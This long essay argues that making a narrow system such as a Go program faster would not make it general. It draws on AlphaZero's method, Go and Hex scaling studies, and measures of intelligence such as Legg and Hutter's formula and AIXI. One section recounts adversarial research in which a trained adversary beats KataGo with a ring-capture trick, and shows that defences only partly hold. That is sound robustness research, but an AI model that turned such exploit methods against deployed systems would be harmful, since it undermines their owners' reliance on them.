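In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The proof shows that they can, under a smooth outside force. According to *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* (Cole, 2026), about 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours, and formal verification, in which a computer checks each step, took another 17. The agents' work adds up to about 880,000 hours, or a century of uninterrupted work for a single agent,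 if one agent could have done it at all. The result mainly shows what a large number of agents can do together. The speed of each agent surely helped, but these totals don't show how much.

Running so many agents was worthwhile only because they could already do advanced mathematics. Ten thousand copies of a Go program would have contributed nothing. It is disputed how much of the decisive insight came from the agents. Ferreira (2026), in *OpenAI solution for the Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy*, reported the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster's claim that his own work on a related proof, done with OpenAI's coding tool Codex, influenced the company's direction. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, some of the insight came from people and the agents contributed mostly labour.

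Human understanding of the proof was also a slower step. Two weeks after the announcement, mathematicians were still trying to make sense of it, according to Landymore (2026), in *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense of How OpenAI's Agents Solved…*. A computer can confirm a proof in hours, but people have to read and understand it at human speed before they can use its ideas elsewhere.

Quality matters more in the case of the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim about polynomial maps, which take several numbers, apply polynomial formulas to them and return the same number of results. The conjecture is that if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is a non-zero constant, which guarantees that the map can be undone near every point, then another polynomial map undoes it everywhere. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions. Ramos, Hulak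 and de Queiroz (2026), who checked the result by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, note that he credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI system Claude Fable with work that led to the map.

Anyone who knows some calculus can verify the counterexample in minutes, but finding it was much harder. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, explains why brute force was unlikely to succeed. The map uses polynomials of degree up to seven, so its determinant could contain as many as 1,329 non-constant terms, all of which must vanish. Three general polynomials of that degree in three variables have only 120 adjustable coefficients each, or 360 in all. Even a search limited to whole-number coefficients between −12 and 12, the range used in this map, would involve about 10⁵⁰³ combinations. A computer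 a thousand times faster would reduce the task to the equivalent of 10⁵⁰⁰.

This case illustrates Pinker's argument about exponential search, and it is evidence against speed as the explanation. Whatever combination of Fable and the mathematicians found the map had some way of looking in the right places, which is quality in Pinker's sense. It is not necessarily quality in Bostrom's stronger sense of thoughts beyond human reach, because mathematicians soon explained the example in geometric terms.

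Von Hippel, who wrote *Einstein-Years*, looked for a test in which calculation was the main difficulty. He reasoned that nobody can tell how hard an idea is to find until somebody finds it, whereas the difficulty of a long calculation is more certain. So he challenged AI companies with a problem from his old field that physicists knew how to solve in principle. *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude solved it within a month. Of the three results, this comes closest to showing what speed can do, since the obstacle was the amount of work. But a general system still had to read the literature, organise the calculation and write the programs before a fast computer could help.

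In *Claude-shaped science* (2026), the physicist Matthew Schwartz describes an experience closer to Davis's thought experiment. He and Claude built a toolkit for exact calculations, and Claude found uses for it in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. Many of these connections were technically correct but scientifically unremarkable. Claude had speed and an impressive range, but at first it lacked a sense of which results were worth having. The connections improved after Schwartz brought in experts who steered the work towards questions that people in those fields cared about.

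### Sciences that have to wait for results

Outside mathematics, the slow steps are already visible. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined a survey of more than 600 scientists with records of 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini. The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and they put most of that time back into research. Nearly half also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses (Gamble, 2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*). Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as analysis and writing get easier, the bottleneck moves to physical experiments and to checking results.

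The growing backlog of untested hypotheses that scientists report is what Amdahl's reasoning would predict when only some steps get faster. The evidence is self-reported, and a backlog is not necessarily a bad sign, since a laboratory with more hypotheses can pick better ones to test. People are also a slow step. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found that academic scientists who use ChatGPT asked for clarification, checks or changes after about a third of its answers.

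Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) uses 207,000 research sessions with Claude to examine how much AI might accelerate research. If researchers made full use of what AI can do now, it could take over between 27 and 52 per cent of their hours, with a median of 38 per cent, according to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026). By Amdahl's formula, removing 38 per cent of the work would make research as a whole about 1.6 times faster.

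A Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), reports that research output in statistics and computer science would roughly double with present AI abilities, and would rise 15- or 16-fold if AI took over every step that is not physical. The study presents these figures as scenarios, not forecasts. In a simple Amdahl calculation, a ceiling of 16 would mean that about 6 per cent of the work is physical. Biology and chemistry have less to gain because laboratory work slows them down, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026).

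If experiments are the scarce resource, the best way to speed up such a field is to learn more from each one. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models do this in AI research. Its eight open-ended tasks included choosing training data and fine-tuning a model. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent, the same in every run, wrote the code. Each run had one graphics processor for up to 40 hours of experiments. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each task served as the standard.

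The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, so it could reach the same score with less than half the experimental time. The estimate is rough because there were so few tasks, and the plausible range is 1.15 to 4.37. Efficiency among leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. Their final scores, regardless of computing used, have doubled only every 14.6 months throughout.

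TasteVal mainly measures the quality of a model's thinking, because it counts the time spent on experiments but not the time spent thinking. Speed may still help indirectly, since a model that thinks quickly can consider more designs before choosing one. Adding more agents helps less, because even ten thousand of them would have to wait for an experiment's result before they could use it. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that a longer run gives a researcher more rounds in which to learn from results, whereas a larger cluster only allows more experiments in each round.

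These gains could feed back into AI development. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the substitution naive, and it assumes that the trend continues and that their tasks represent research at the leading companies. The tasks also give unusually quick feedback, and every experiment runs inside a computer. Choosing well may be harder in a field such as drug development, where a single trial can take years and researchers have far fewer results to learn from.

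## What more speed gives a Go program

A Go program spends nearly all its time calculating, so *p* in Amdahl's formula is close to 1. A drug developer, by contrast, may wait years for a trial result. If extra speed can transform a narrow system, Go is one of the most likely places for it to happen.

AlphaZero is a good program to follow step by step because many strong Go programs since 2017, including KataGo, work in much the same way. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the method.

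### From a board to a move

AlphaZero first turns the Go board into 17 grids of 19 by 19 points, a total of 6,137 ones and zeros. Eight grids mark the stones of the player to move in the current position and the seven before it, another eight do the same for the opponent's stones, and the last records whose turn it is. Apart from the rules of Go, which DeepMind built in, the program has no other information during a game.

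A neural network takes these numbers and produces two outputs. The first is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing, which shows how promising each move looks. The second is the expected result for the player to move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

The program could simply play the most probable move, but it uses the network to guide a search instead. It builds a tree of possible continuations, adding one position at a time. Each addition, called a simulation, starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that is not yet there. At every step on the way, the program takes the move with the highest value of

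Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n).

Q is the average expected result of earlier simulations that took this move, and P is the probability that the network gave the move. N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, n is the number that took this move, and c is a constant. The second part of the formula is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. The bonus shrinks as n grows, so the search continues to favor a move only if its results are good.

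Suppose 100 simulations have passed through a position and c is 1. The network gave move A a probability of 50 per cent, and 79 simulations have tried it, with an average result of 0.10. The network gave move B a probability of 10 per cent, and nine simulations have tried it, with an average result of 0.20. Move A scores 0.10 + 0.5 × 10/80, or about 0.16, and move B scores 0.20 + 0.1 × 10/10, or 0.30, so the next simulation tries B.

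When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates that position, and the program includes the result in the average for every move along the path. When the search ends in a match, the program plays the move that the most simulations have tried.

### From games to a better network

The network begins with random parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its outputs, and so plays at random. It improves by playing both sides of a very large number of games, with 800 simulations for each move. Every position in a finished game provides a training example with three parts: the board, the share of simulations that went to each move, and the final result. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters to reduce the quantity

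(z − v)² − π · log **p** + k‖θ‖².

The first term compares the network's expected result, v, with the actual result, z. The second compares its move probabilities, **p**, with the search's choices, π. The third penalizes very large parameters, θ, and k sets the size of the penalty. The search usually picks better moves than the network would alone, so the network improves by learning to imitate the search. The next search then uses the improved network, and the cycle repeats.

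For Go, Silver and colleagues ran this cycle for 34 hours and 21 million games. They used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to play the games and 64 newer ones to adjust the network. After eight hours, the network was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. They used the same method for chess and shogi but trained a separate network for each game. Researchers have since adapted the method to other fields, but a trained Go network can't simply switch to another game. The chess network, for example, takes 119 grids of eight by eight squares, so it could not take a Go board as input.

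| Step | What the program computes | What a faster computer adds |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the board | 17 grids describing recent Go positions | Almost nothing |
| Running the network | 362 move probabilities and an expected result | More positions evaluated per second |
| Searching | Visit counts and average results for moves | More simulations per move |
| Self-play | Finished games of Go | More games per day |
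| Training | Parameters that better predict moves and results | More adjustments per day |

Every quantity in the table concerns Go positions, moves or results, or the parameters that predict them. Networks develop internal features that nobody planned, but however long this training runs, it favours only features that help predict Go moves and results. Playing a thousand times as many games would add no information about power supplies or people.

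### A thousand times faster

A computer a thousand times as fast could repeat AlphaZero's 34 hours of Go training in about two minutes, or play 21 billion games in the original time. During a match, it could run 800,000 simulations in the time that 800 used to take. More training games or more simulations should make the program play better, and several researchers have measured by how much.

The strength a Go program gains from more speed is usually measured in Elo points. A lead of 200 points means odds of about three to one in favour of the stronger player, and a lead of 400 means ten to one. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates the rating of one KataGo network with different amounts of search, using a scale for human professionals on which the top player then stood at 3,845.

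| Simulations per move | Estimated rating | Comparable human players |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 2,738 | Weak professionals |
| 8 | 3,063 | The world's top 500 |
| 512 | 4,500 | None |

KataGo went from the level of a weak professional to far beyond any human when it was given 512 times as much search with the same network. The ratings are rough because Wang and colleagues estimated them through a chain of comparisons between programs, but they are still good evidence that speed matters a great deal within Go. They also qualify Morse's view that a top program's advantage lies in its judgment of positions, since this network's judgment alone would not have beaten the best humans.

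Wang and colleagues also found that each tenfold increase in search adds roughly the same number of rating points. For an older KataGo network, they extrapolated a gain of about 834 points between 1,600 and 80,000 simulations per move, or about 490 points per tenfold increase. If that rate held, a thousandfold speed-up would add nearly 1,500 points, and the faster copy would be favored to beat the slower one by almost 5,000 to one.

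In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) found almost the same slope in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Hex suits such experiments because its board is easy to resize. Jones trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 and rated 2,800 snapshots of them from about 700 million games. Between random and perfect play, ten times as much computing power added about 500 points. A program with twice its opponent's computing power won about two games in three.

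Jones increased computing power partly by using larger networks, so these figures do not measure speed alone. A separate experiment kept the networks fixed and changed only the amount of search during play, and more search still made them stronger, up to a point. Jones also found that ten times as much training could replace about fifteen times as much search during play, so a designer can use a faster computer's extra power for either. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that Neumann and Gros found that playing strength grew similarly with computing power in Connect Four and Pentago.

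Gaining the same number of points from each tenfold increase in speed is a form of diminishing returns. If the first thousandfold increase adds 1,500 points, the next 1,500 require a machine a million times as fast as the original. This is partly because the number of possible continuations multiplies with each move. A typical Go position has perhaps 250 legal moves, so a program that followed all of them would need 250 times as much calculation to look one move further ahead. A thousandfold speed-up would add only one and a quarter moves of depth. If a good network narrows the choice to three moves at each turn, the same speed-up adds a little over six.

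Jones also looked for sudden jumps in strength, which might have meant that a network had reached some key insight, but found none. Jones notes that this could be peculiar to Hex, with its simple rules. The results resemble a toy model that Jones credits to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. In the model, each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computing power, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins two times in three, as in the experiments. Jones cautiously suggests that the number of strategies each program has may be proportional to its computing power. If so, extra speed would give a program more strategies to choose from, all of them for playing Hex.

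### Perfect play

Jones's curves stop rising when the programs reach perfect play. On the 9 by 9 board, one graphics card could train a program to that level in just under three hours. Making the board one cell longer on each side multiplied the computing power needed by about seven. If that trend continues on larger boards, a thousandfold speed-up would extend perfect play only from 9 by 9 to 12 by 12.

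Hutter uses games of varying difficulty to explain how intelligence within a limited world could have an upper bound. In noughts and crosses, a program can easily reach that bound by playing against itself. Chess also has an optimal strategy, following every line of play to the end of the game, but the calculation is far too long to carry out. Hutter suspects that a computer made from all the matter in the universe could perhaps play perfect chess, but probably not perfect Go.

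The table shows how long a computer would need just to list every position, at 10¹⁸ positions a second and at a thousand times that speed. *Learning to Play* gives the total number of positions for chess and shogi.

| Game | Approximate number of positions | Time at 10¹⁸ a second | Time at 10²¹ a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | 5,478 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds | 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ seconds |
| Chess | 10⁴⁷ | 10²⁹ seconds | 10²⁶ seconds |
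| Shogi | 10⁷¹ | 10⁵³ seconds | 10⁵⁰ seconds |
| Go | 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ | 2 × 10¹⁵² seconds | 2 × 10¹⁴⁹ seconds |

The universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old, so for Go the thousandfold speed-up makes no practical difference. A program can skip lines of play that cannot affect the answer, so it might not need to visit every position to find the best move. Even if it needed to visit only the square root of the total, about 10⁸⁵ positions, the faster machine would take about 10⁶⁴ seconds.

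Nobody knows how close today's programs are to perfect play. Go players used to guess that a top professional would need a head start of about three stones against a perfect opponent. Shin Jinseo beat KataGo with a head start of two stones, winning the close second game of their match by four and a half points after 290 moves (천, 2026, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*). Three games are little evidence, and the old guess may be wrong. But if it is roughly right, programs have already covered much of the distance between the best humans and perfect play.

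A perfect Go program would still only choose one of 362 moves on each turn. Making it faster would shorten the wait for each move without improving the move. If perfect play in chess leads to a draw, as most experts believe, a perfect chess program could not be sure of beating a weaker opponent that avoided serious mistakes.

### Fewer positions, better judged

A program can also become stronger at a game without becoming faster. In 2017, AlphaZero played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, with one minute for each move. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million, nearly 900 times as many. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. In shogi, it examined 40,000 positions a second, while the program Elmo examined 35 million. AlphaZero won 90 of those games, drew two and lost eight.

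Stockfish at that time scored positions with a formula based on features people had designed, such as the value of the pieces and the safety of the king. The formula was quick to calculate, so Stockfish could score an enormous number of positions. AlphaZero ran a large neural network on each position, which took much longer but did more to direct the search towards promising moves.

The number of positions examined is a poor measure of total computation, because AlphaZero did far more work on each position than Stockfish did. The hardware also differed, with AlphaZero running on four specialised chips and Stockfish on 64 threads of ordinary processors. The match shows that a program can examine far fewer positions and still play better, though it does not prove that AlphaZero won with less computing power. AlphaZero's better judgment also made extra time more useful to it. Silver and colleagues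 found that its rating rose faster than Stockfish's when both had longer to think.

Stockfish has since combined the two approaches. Version 18, released in 2026, uses a neural network to evaluate positions and can search more than 500 million positions a second on the most powerful hardware. According to its release notes, it is stronger than any human even on old or cheap computers, so it can lose a great deal of speed and remain superhuman.

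In 2026 KataGo's developers released networks based on the transformer, the design behind large language models. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reported in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that the new network gave much stronger analysis with the same number of simulations and at nearly the same speed, and that it misread fewer complicated fights. The company has an interest in praising its product, but its account at least separates the effect of a better network from that of more search. Faster computers can help developers train such networks, but a faster computer would not have replaced KataGo's old design with the new one.

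### How a weak player beats KataGo

The ratings in the earlier table describe play against ordinary opponents. Wang and colleagues tested KataGo against an adversary, a program built specifically to beat it. They trained the adversary on games against a fixed copy of KataGo, and it could run KataGo's network during its own search to predict KataGo's replies. Its training took about one million games, compared with KataGo's 57 million, and about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

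The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning usually stays above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. Yet the adversary is a poor player and loses to human amateurs.

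Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo much more search:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1,000,000 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 72% |

At the highest setting, KataGo had more than 2,400 times its original search and would have needed over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, yet it still lost nearly three games in four. The results at the two higher settings are less precise because each comes from only 50 games. Taken at face value, they imply that the extra search added about 460 Elo points against the adversary. If the usual relationship held that far, the same increase in search would add more than 1,600 points against ordinary opponents.

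The search averages the network's estimates over many positions, which helps to explain the difference. Silver and colleagues point out that errors in these estimates tend to cancel out. But errors in the same direction do not cancel, so if the network wrongly judges the ring to be safe in nearly every position the search reaches, more simulations mostly repeat the mistake. They correct it only when some of them reach the capture itself, or a position close enough to it for the network to judge correctly.

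People can use the trick too. One member of the team, a strong Go player, learned it from records of the adversary's games and then won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without computer help. The same player won even after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. The player also beat KataGo when it was running 100,000 simulations per move.

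KataGo had already played 57 million games against itself, and the weakness remained. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) suggests that self-play may be part of the cause. A program that meets only opponents of its own strength and style may rarely have to deal with positions that both sides misjudge. A thousand times as many games might eventually expose the problem, but nobody has shown that they would. Wang and colleagues found the weakness by training a different kind of opponent.

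### Attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions that involved such rings. This worked well against the original adversary. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, the adversary won 47 per cent of games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move and 17.5 per cent when it ran 100,000.

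Tseng and colleagues tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was the developers' own, using versions of KataGo that had received at least twice as much of this special training. The second alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's usual type of network with a vision transformer, in case the usual design caused the vulnerability. They then trained new adversaries against each version. The table gives results with 65,536 simulations per move, a very large amount of search.

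| Defence | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|
| Training from ring positions (KataGo of May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three adversaries used versions of the ring. Human players found the differences subtle and could defend against each version about equally easily, but what the program had learned about one version did not reliably carry over to the next.

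More search did help against some attacks. In one new attack, which leads KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, the adversary beat the December 2023 version in 91 per cent of games at 512 simulations per move, but won less often as KataGo's search increased. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research by FAR.AI, the institute that led it, reports that a ring attack on the same version won 65 per cent of games at 4,096 simulations and 27 per cent at 65,536. The clearest improvement came after the nine rounds of training, when another adversary won 81 per cent of games at 512 simulations but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Speed is therefore a useful defence against only some attacks, and the program's owners cannot know in advance which kind they will face.

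The researchers' project website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that variants of the ring attack still beat all three defences. KataGo's 2026 transformer networks are stronger in ordinary play, but given the vision transformer's results, there is no reason to assume that a new design removes the weakness. Shin's win in July 2026 seems to have come from ordinary play, because it was narrow and the ring attack normally ends with the loss of a huge group.

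Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it seemed unusually easy to make an AI system reliable there. Go programs are far stronger than people, an attacker can only make legal moves, and even a novice can learn to defend against the ring. The team expects reliability to be harder to achieve in open-ended applications, where an opponent has many more ways to attack.

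## Measures of generality, and algorithms for which speed would be enough

Elo points measure strength at one game, so they can't show whether a faster Go program has become more general. Several researchers have proposed measures that cover many tasks. The most precise is a formula that Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg published in 2007.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment here is anything that takes the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the player wins money for a correct guess. The formula turns the definition into a number:

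Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Υ is the overall score of the agent π, which is a rule that picks each action based on everything that has happened so far. The sum Σ runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ on a chosen reference computer. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit of that length.

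The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Legg and Hutter point out that IQ tests rely on it too. The expected answer after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

In a toy version with three environments, the first rewards pressing one particular button, the second alternating between two buttons, and the third winning a board game. Suppose the environments' shortest descriptions take 2, 4 and 10 bits. A specialist plays the board game perfectly and earns nothing in the other two environments, while a mediocre generalist earns 0.3 in all three. The table also includes a slower copy of the specialist, which has less time to search and earns only 0.6 at the board game.

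| Environment | K | Weight | Slow specialist | Perfect specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One button | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Two buttons in turn | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Board game | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.3 |
| **Υ** | | | 0.0006 | 0.001 | 0.094 |

The generalist scores almost a hundred times as much as the perfect specialist. Extra speed can raise the specialist's score from 0.0006 to only 0.001, because its score cannot exceed the weight of its one game. Legg and Hutter similarly put Deep Blue's score below that of a very simple agent that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. They add that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reprogrammed it.

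The size of the gap depends heavily on the weights, which not everyone accepts. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) estimates that environments of four bits or fewer would carry about 95 per cent of the total weight, so a genius who was bad at very simple things would score poorly. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The choice of reference computer also matters, as Legg and Hutter admit. On a computer with the rules of Go built in, Go would have a very short description and a Go program would score much higher.

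None of these objections helps the argument from speed. If all three toy environments counted equally, the perfect specialist would beat the generalist by 0.33 to 0.30. But with a hundred equally weighted environments, the specialist would score 0.01, while the generalist would still score 0.30 if it kept its average. Whatever the weights, a program that scores zero outside Go cannot have a total score higher than Go's weight.

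### Whether speed should count

Legg and Hutter's formula ignores how long an agent takes to act. The agent and the environment take turns, so two agents that always choose the same actions get the same score, even if one needs a microsecond for each action and the other a century. A faster computer can raise the score only by changing the agent's choices, as it does for the slow specialist.

Legg and Hutter deliberately left limits on computing resources out of their definition of intelligence, considering them "either superfluous, or wrong". A definition need not mention limits that the world imposes anyway, and if somebody discovered a vastly more powerful way to compute, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. Similarly, nobody would call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Their formula does favour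 agents that learn from few observations, but it does not favour agents that calculate faster.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe disagree with measuring intelligence without regard to time. They doubt that a very slow agent could be as intelligent as a very quick one that gives the same answers, and they worry that ignoring time makes intelligence look too easy to build, since an exhaustive search would qualify. They therefore designed a timed test that begins with a very simple environment and a time slot of one microsecond. The slot grows by 50% with each new environment, and the environments get harder when the agent earns positive rewards and easier when it earns negative ones. The final score is the average reward.

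An agent that needs a full second for each action would earn nothing in the first 35 environments, because time would run out before it could act. A ten-minute test has room for about 48 environments, so this agent could act in only 13. A copy a thousand times as fast would miss only the first 18. Speed therefore matters a good deal in a short test, but Hernández-Orallo and Dowe note that it matters less in longer tests.

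The test is also designed so that speed alone earns nothing. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and the environments are chosen so that an agent acting at random has an expected score of 0, however fast it is and however long the test lasts. A Go program that could not interpret what it received from the environments would presumably do no better.

*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) also sets time limits, but suggests measuring them in processor instructions instead of seconds so that the result depends as little as possible on the hardware. Under that rule, a faster computer does not change a program's score, even at Go.

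### Learning, breadth and quick reactions

The AI researcher François Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by performance. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, taking into account how much a system already knew, how much experience it needed and how far the new tasks differ from what it has met before. Skill is the output of this process. By giving a system unlimited practice or built-in knowledge, a designer can make it very skilful even though it can barely generalise.

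AlphaZero fits that description well. It played 21 million games of Go in training, whereas a person who played ten games a day for 40 years would play fewer than 150,000. This comparison somewhat favors people, who start with a lot of other knowledge and can learn from teachers. A faster computer gets through the games sooner, but the program still needs as many of them, so it is no more efficient in Chollet's sense. If its owners used the extra speed to play more games, it would gain some skill but would need much more experience to do so.

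Chollet's definition has critics too. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all of intelligence. Chollet's benchmark, ARC-AGI, consists of abstract puzzles that are easy for people and designed to resist memorisation and brute force. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark may only measure talent for one kind of puzzle. Even so, anyone who thinks generality includes the capacity to learn new things has a reason to discount speed at a task the system has already learned.

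In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented *Levels of AGI*, which sorts systems by performance, or how well they do a task compared with people, and by breadth, or the range of tasks at which they reach a given standard. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a general system that matches human abilities. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the table of levels, which lists AlphaZero and Stockfish as "superhuman narrow AI", meaning AI that outperforms every human at its task. Deep Blue and AlphaGo are one level lower, as "virtuoso narrow AI", which matches at least the top one per cent of skilled adults.

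Extra speed can move a system up this table. Extra search raised KataGo from weak professional strength to far beyond any human, which probably moved it from the virtuoso level to superhuman. But KataGo remains in the narrow column, and a system already in the top row cannot move any higher.

Two columns are a crude way to measure breadth. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise the framework for treating generality as all or nothing. Their own *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades generality in five levels, by how many tasks a system masters and how different those tasks are. A Go program that gets faster still masters only Go, so its level would not change on this scale either.

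Some measures count speed as a separate ability. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence and gives each a tenth of the total score. The ten include speed, general knowledge, reasoning and long-term memory. On this measure, GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, 57 per cent.

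A Go program made a thousand times faster would still score zero on this scale, even on the speed tests. The ten speed tests include reading a passage, copying text, multiplying small numbers, reacting to a signal and moving a mouse pointer. The program cannot take any of these tasks as input, so the number of Go positions it can evaluate per second does not affect its score.

A system with full marks for speed and none for anything else would score only 10 per cent in total, and critics think this is too generous. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90 per cent for speed and zero for storing new memories. It would earn nine points for speed but retain nothing from one session to the next. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects more generally that an average lets one outstanding ability hide the complete absence of another. Hendrycks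 and colleagues acknowledge the problem, comparing a mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest parts. They recommend reporting all ten scores as well as the total.

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), including Legg, also list ten mental abilities in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* but leave speed out. They reason that speed is only partly a mental ability, because a system can become quicker through better hardware or a faster network connection as well as through a good strategy. They would still measure speed separately for every kind of task, because a correct answer can come too late, as when a self-driving car recognises a hazard only after hitting it.

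### AIXI, which is general from the start

On all these measures, a faster Go program gains little or nothing beyond Go. But for a few other algorithms, at least in theory, extra speed would be enough to produce world-altering capabilities.

The purest example is AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent. It starts with every computable environment as a possible description of its situation and gives the simplest ones the most weight. It rules out descriptions as they fail to fit its observations. Before each action, it works through every possible future in every remaining environment and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

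AIXI gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure. If it were given Go to play, it would have to discover the rules from its observations and rewards, but it would eventually play perfectly. It could then learn chess, or how to run a warehouse, without any change to its design. It would still make mistakes while learning, and in some environments it couldn't recover from them. If one of two doors leads to a pit and nothing indicates which, even AIXI may fall in. Legg and Hutter therefore claim only that AIXI's performance converges to the optimum wherever that is possible for a general agent.

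No computer can run AIXI, because no program can work out K for every environment. Even if one could, evaluating all the possible futures would be infeasible. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that an environment with a short description can still take enormous calculation to predict. The rules of Go, for example, fit on a page, but perfect play is out of reach.

It is also uncertain how much more intelligent than people a machine close to AIXI would be. Hutter expects that intelligence can go well beyond the human level, but he cannot rule out that people are already near the upper limit. If they are, even machines with enormous computing power would be more intelligent than people, but not incomprehensibly so.

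### The price of ten more bits

Hutter also designed a version that a computer could run in principle. It is called AIXItl after its two limits, a maximum program length of *l* bits and a maximum running time of *t* steps per action. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes the basic idea, which is to run every program within these limits. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will bring, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate.

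A program could win this contest by overestimating its reward. To prevent that, AIXItl first searches for mathematical proofs that particular programs never do so, and admits only the programs for which it finds a proof. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* gives the time this search takes, which grows exponentially with the length of the proofs.

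There are about 2^*l* programs of up to *l* bits, and each can run for *t* steps, so the cost of one action is roughly

*t* × 2^*l* steps.

Each extra bit of program length doubles the computation required. As with Pinker's search through theories, a thousandfold speed-up therefore allows programs only about ten bits longer.

Suppose a computer performs 10¹⁸ steps a second, AIXItl has one second for each action, and each program may run for a million steps. The computer can then try about 10¹² programs per action, enough to cover every program up to about 40 bits long, which is the length of five ordinary letters of text.

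| Speed of the computer | Longest programs it can try | Equivalent length in text |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ steps a second | 40 bits | 5 letters |
| A thousand times faster | 50 bits | 6 letters |
| A million times faster | 60 bits | 7 letters |
| A billion times faster | 70 bits | 8 letters |

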